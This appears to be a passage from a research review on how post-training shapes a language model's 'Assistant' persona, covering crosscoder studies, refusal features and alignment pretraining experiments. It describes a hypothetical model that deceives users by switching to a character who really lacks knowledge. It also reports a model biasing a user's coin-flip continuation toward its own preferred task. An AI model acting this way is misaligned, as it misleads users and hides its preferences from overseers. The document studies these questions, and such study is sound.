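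The rank experiment with Qwen2.5 is hard to explain with a simple version of the persona account. The examples are the same whether the update has rank 1 or rank 64, so the question "what sort of person would write this?" has the same answer. Yet only the low-rank updates led to much broad misconduct. The account also needs to explain when fine-tuning changes a network's character and when it just teaches the task.

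The account is also hard to refute. Assistants make mistakes that few people would, such as claiming that 9.11 is greater than 9.9. Marks and colleagues attribute these to the limits of the underlying network, much as a novelist who believes that water boils at 50°C might write a character who makes the same mistake. Each such explanation is reasonable, but if humanlike behaviour counts as evidence for the account and strange behaviour counts as poor execution, behaviour alone can hardly count against it.

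Comparing models' internal features is a better test. *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (2025) used a crosscoder, which learns one shared list of features for a base model and its chat version and estimates how strongly each model uses each feature. Some features belonged only to the chat model, but according to Marks and colleagues, these were under 1% of the total. In this and other studies, the features specific to post-trained models often concerned refusals, false information in the prompt, questions about the model's emotions, or the markers between conversation turns.

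These features can still be important even though their share is under 1%. One feature that triggers refusals could affect more conversations than thousands of features for rare topics, just as a small weight change can have a large effect on the outputs. Marks and colleagues say they have no good way to tell whether a new refusal feature is a new mechanism or an extension of a character that the base model already represented.

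Post-training can affect text that the Assistant does not write. In one experiment, Marks and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 an unfinished message from a user who was about to flip a coin to choose between a task the model tends to prefer and a harmful one. The model had to continue the user's message, so the natural prediction was an even chance of each outcome. In one version, it gave 88% probability to the side that led to the preferred task and 1% to the other. Over 50 versions, the post-trained model systematically favoured the preferred outcome, while its base model typically stayed near 50%.

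A model that was purely simulating the user would not be expected to do this. Perhaps the Assistant's traits carry over to every character the model writes. Or perhaps the network itself has acquired preferences, and the Assistant is only the form in which they usually appear. The experiment cannot distinguish between these explanations, but it shows that post-training changed more than the text the model writes as the Assistant.

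*The Assistant as a Privileged Persona* (2026) reports that post-trained models, unlike base models, can recognise when they are generating a text themselves. When a model played other characters, such as a pirate or a dragon, its judgements of who had written a text still depended on how surprising the text would be to the Assistant. The Assistant therefore seems to serve as a reference point for the other characters, which one would not expect if training had merely selected it from the many characters a model can play.

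Marks and colleagues also describe how bad conduct could arise without a bad character. Suppose a model can simulate Alice, who knows about events up to 2025, and Bob, whose knowledge stops in 2020. Developers train it to be knowledgeable but to deny knowing anything about the 2024 Olympics. It could learn to play a dishonest Alice or to switch to Bob whenever the Olympics come up. Bob would be telling the truth, but the system as a whole would deceive its users. The deception would come from a switching rule learned in post-training, and studying each character separately would not reveal it.

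They expect that more post-training will give such mechanisms more opportunity to form. Reinforcement learning can produce goal-directed behaviour in networks with no pretraining, as it did for chess and Go. However, they did not find that their account had become less useful during 2025, when post-training grew substantially.

### Values in the pretraining data

If post-training draws the Assistant from characters in the pretraining data, changing those data should change the Assistant. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) raises the concern behind this idea, that an assistant assembled from fragments of many people's characters may inherit values its developers never intended. The paper defines a persona by the values that stay constant across everything a person writes, whether formal or casual, so a change of tone in post-training would not count as a change of persona.

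Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, pretrained language models with 6.9 billion weights on different amounts of text about how AI systems behave. Adding more synthetic documents about misaligned AI made the models' behaviour noticeably worse, while adding more documents about well-behaved AI reduced their misalignment score from 45% to 9%. Post-training reduced the differences between the models but did not eliminate them.

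This is stronger evidence than finding a trait's direction in a base model, because the researchers controlled what went into pretraining and followed its effects through to the finished assistant. It counts against the idea that post-training overwrites a model's earlier values. But the differences were smaller after post-training, which shows that post-training also changed conduct in ways that depended on more than the pretraining data. Because the experiment used fairly small models, it is an open question how much of the original difference would survive the far heavier post-training of current commercial models.
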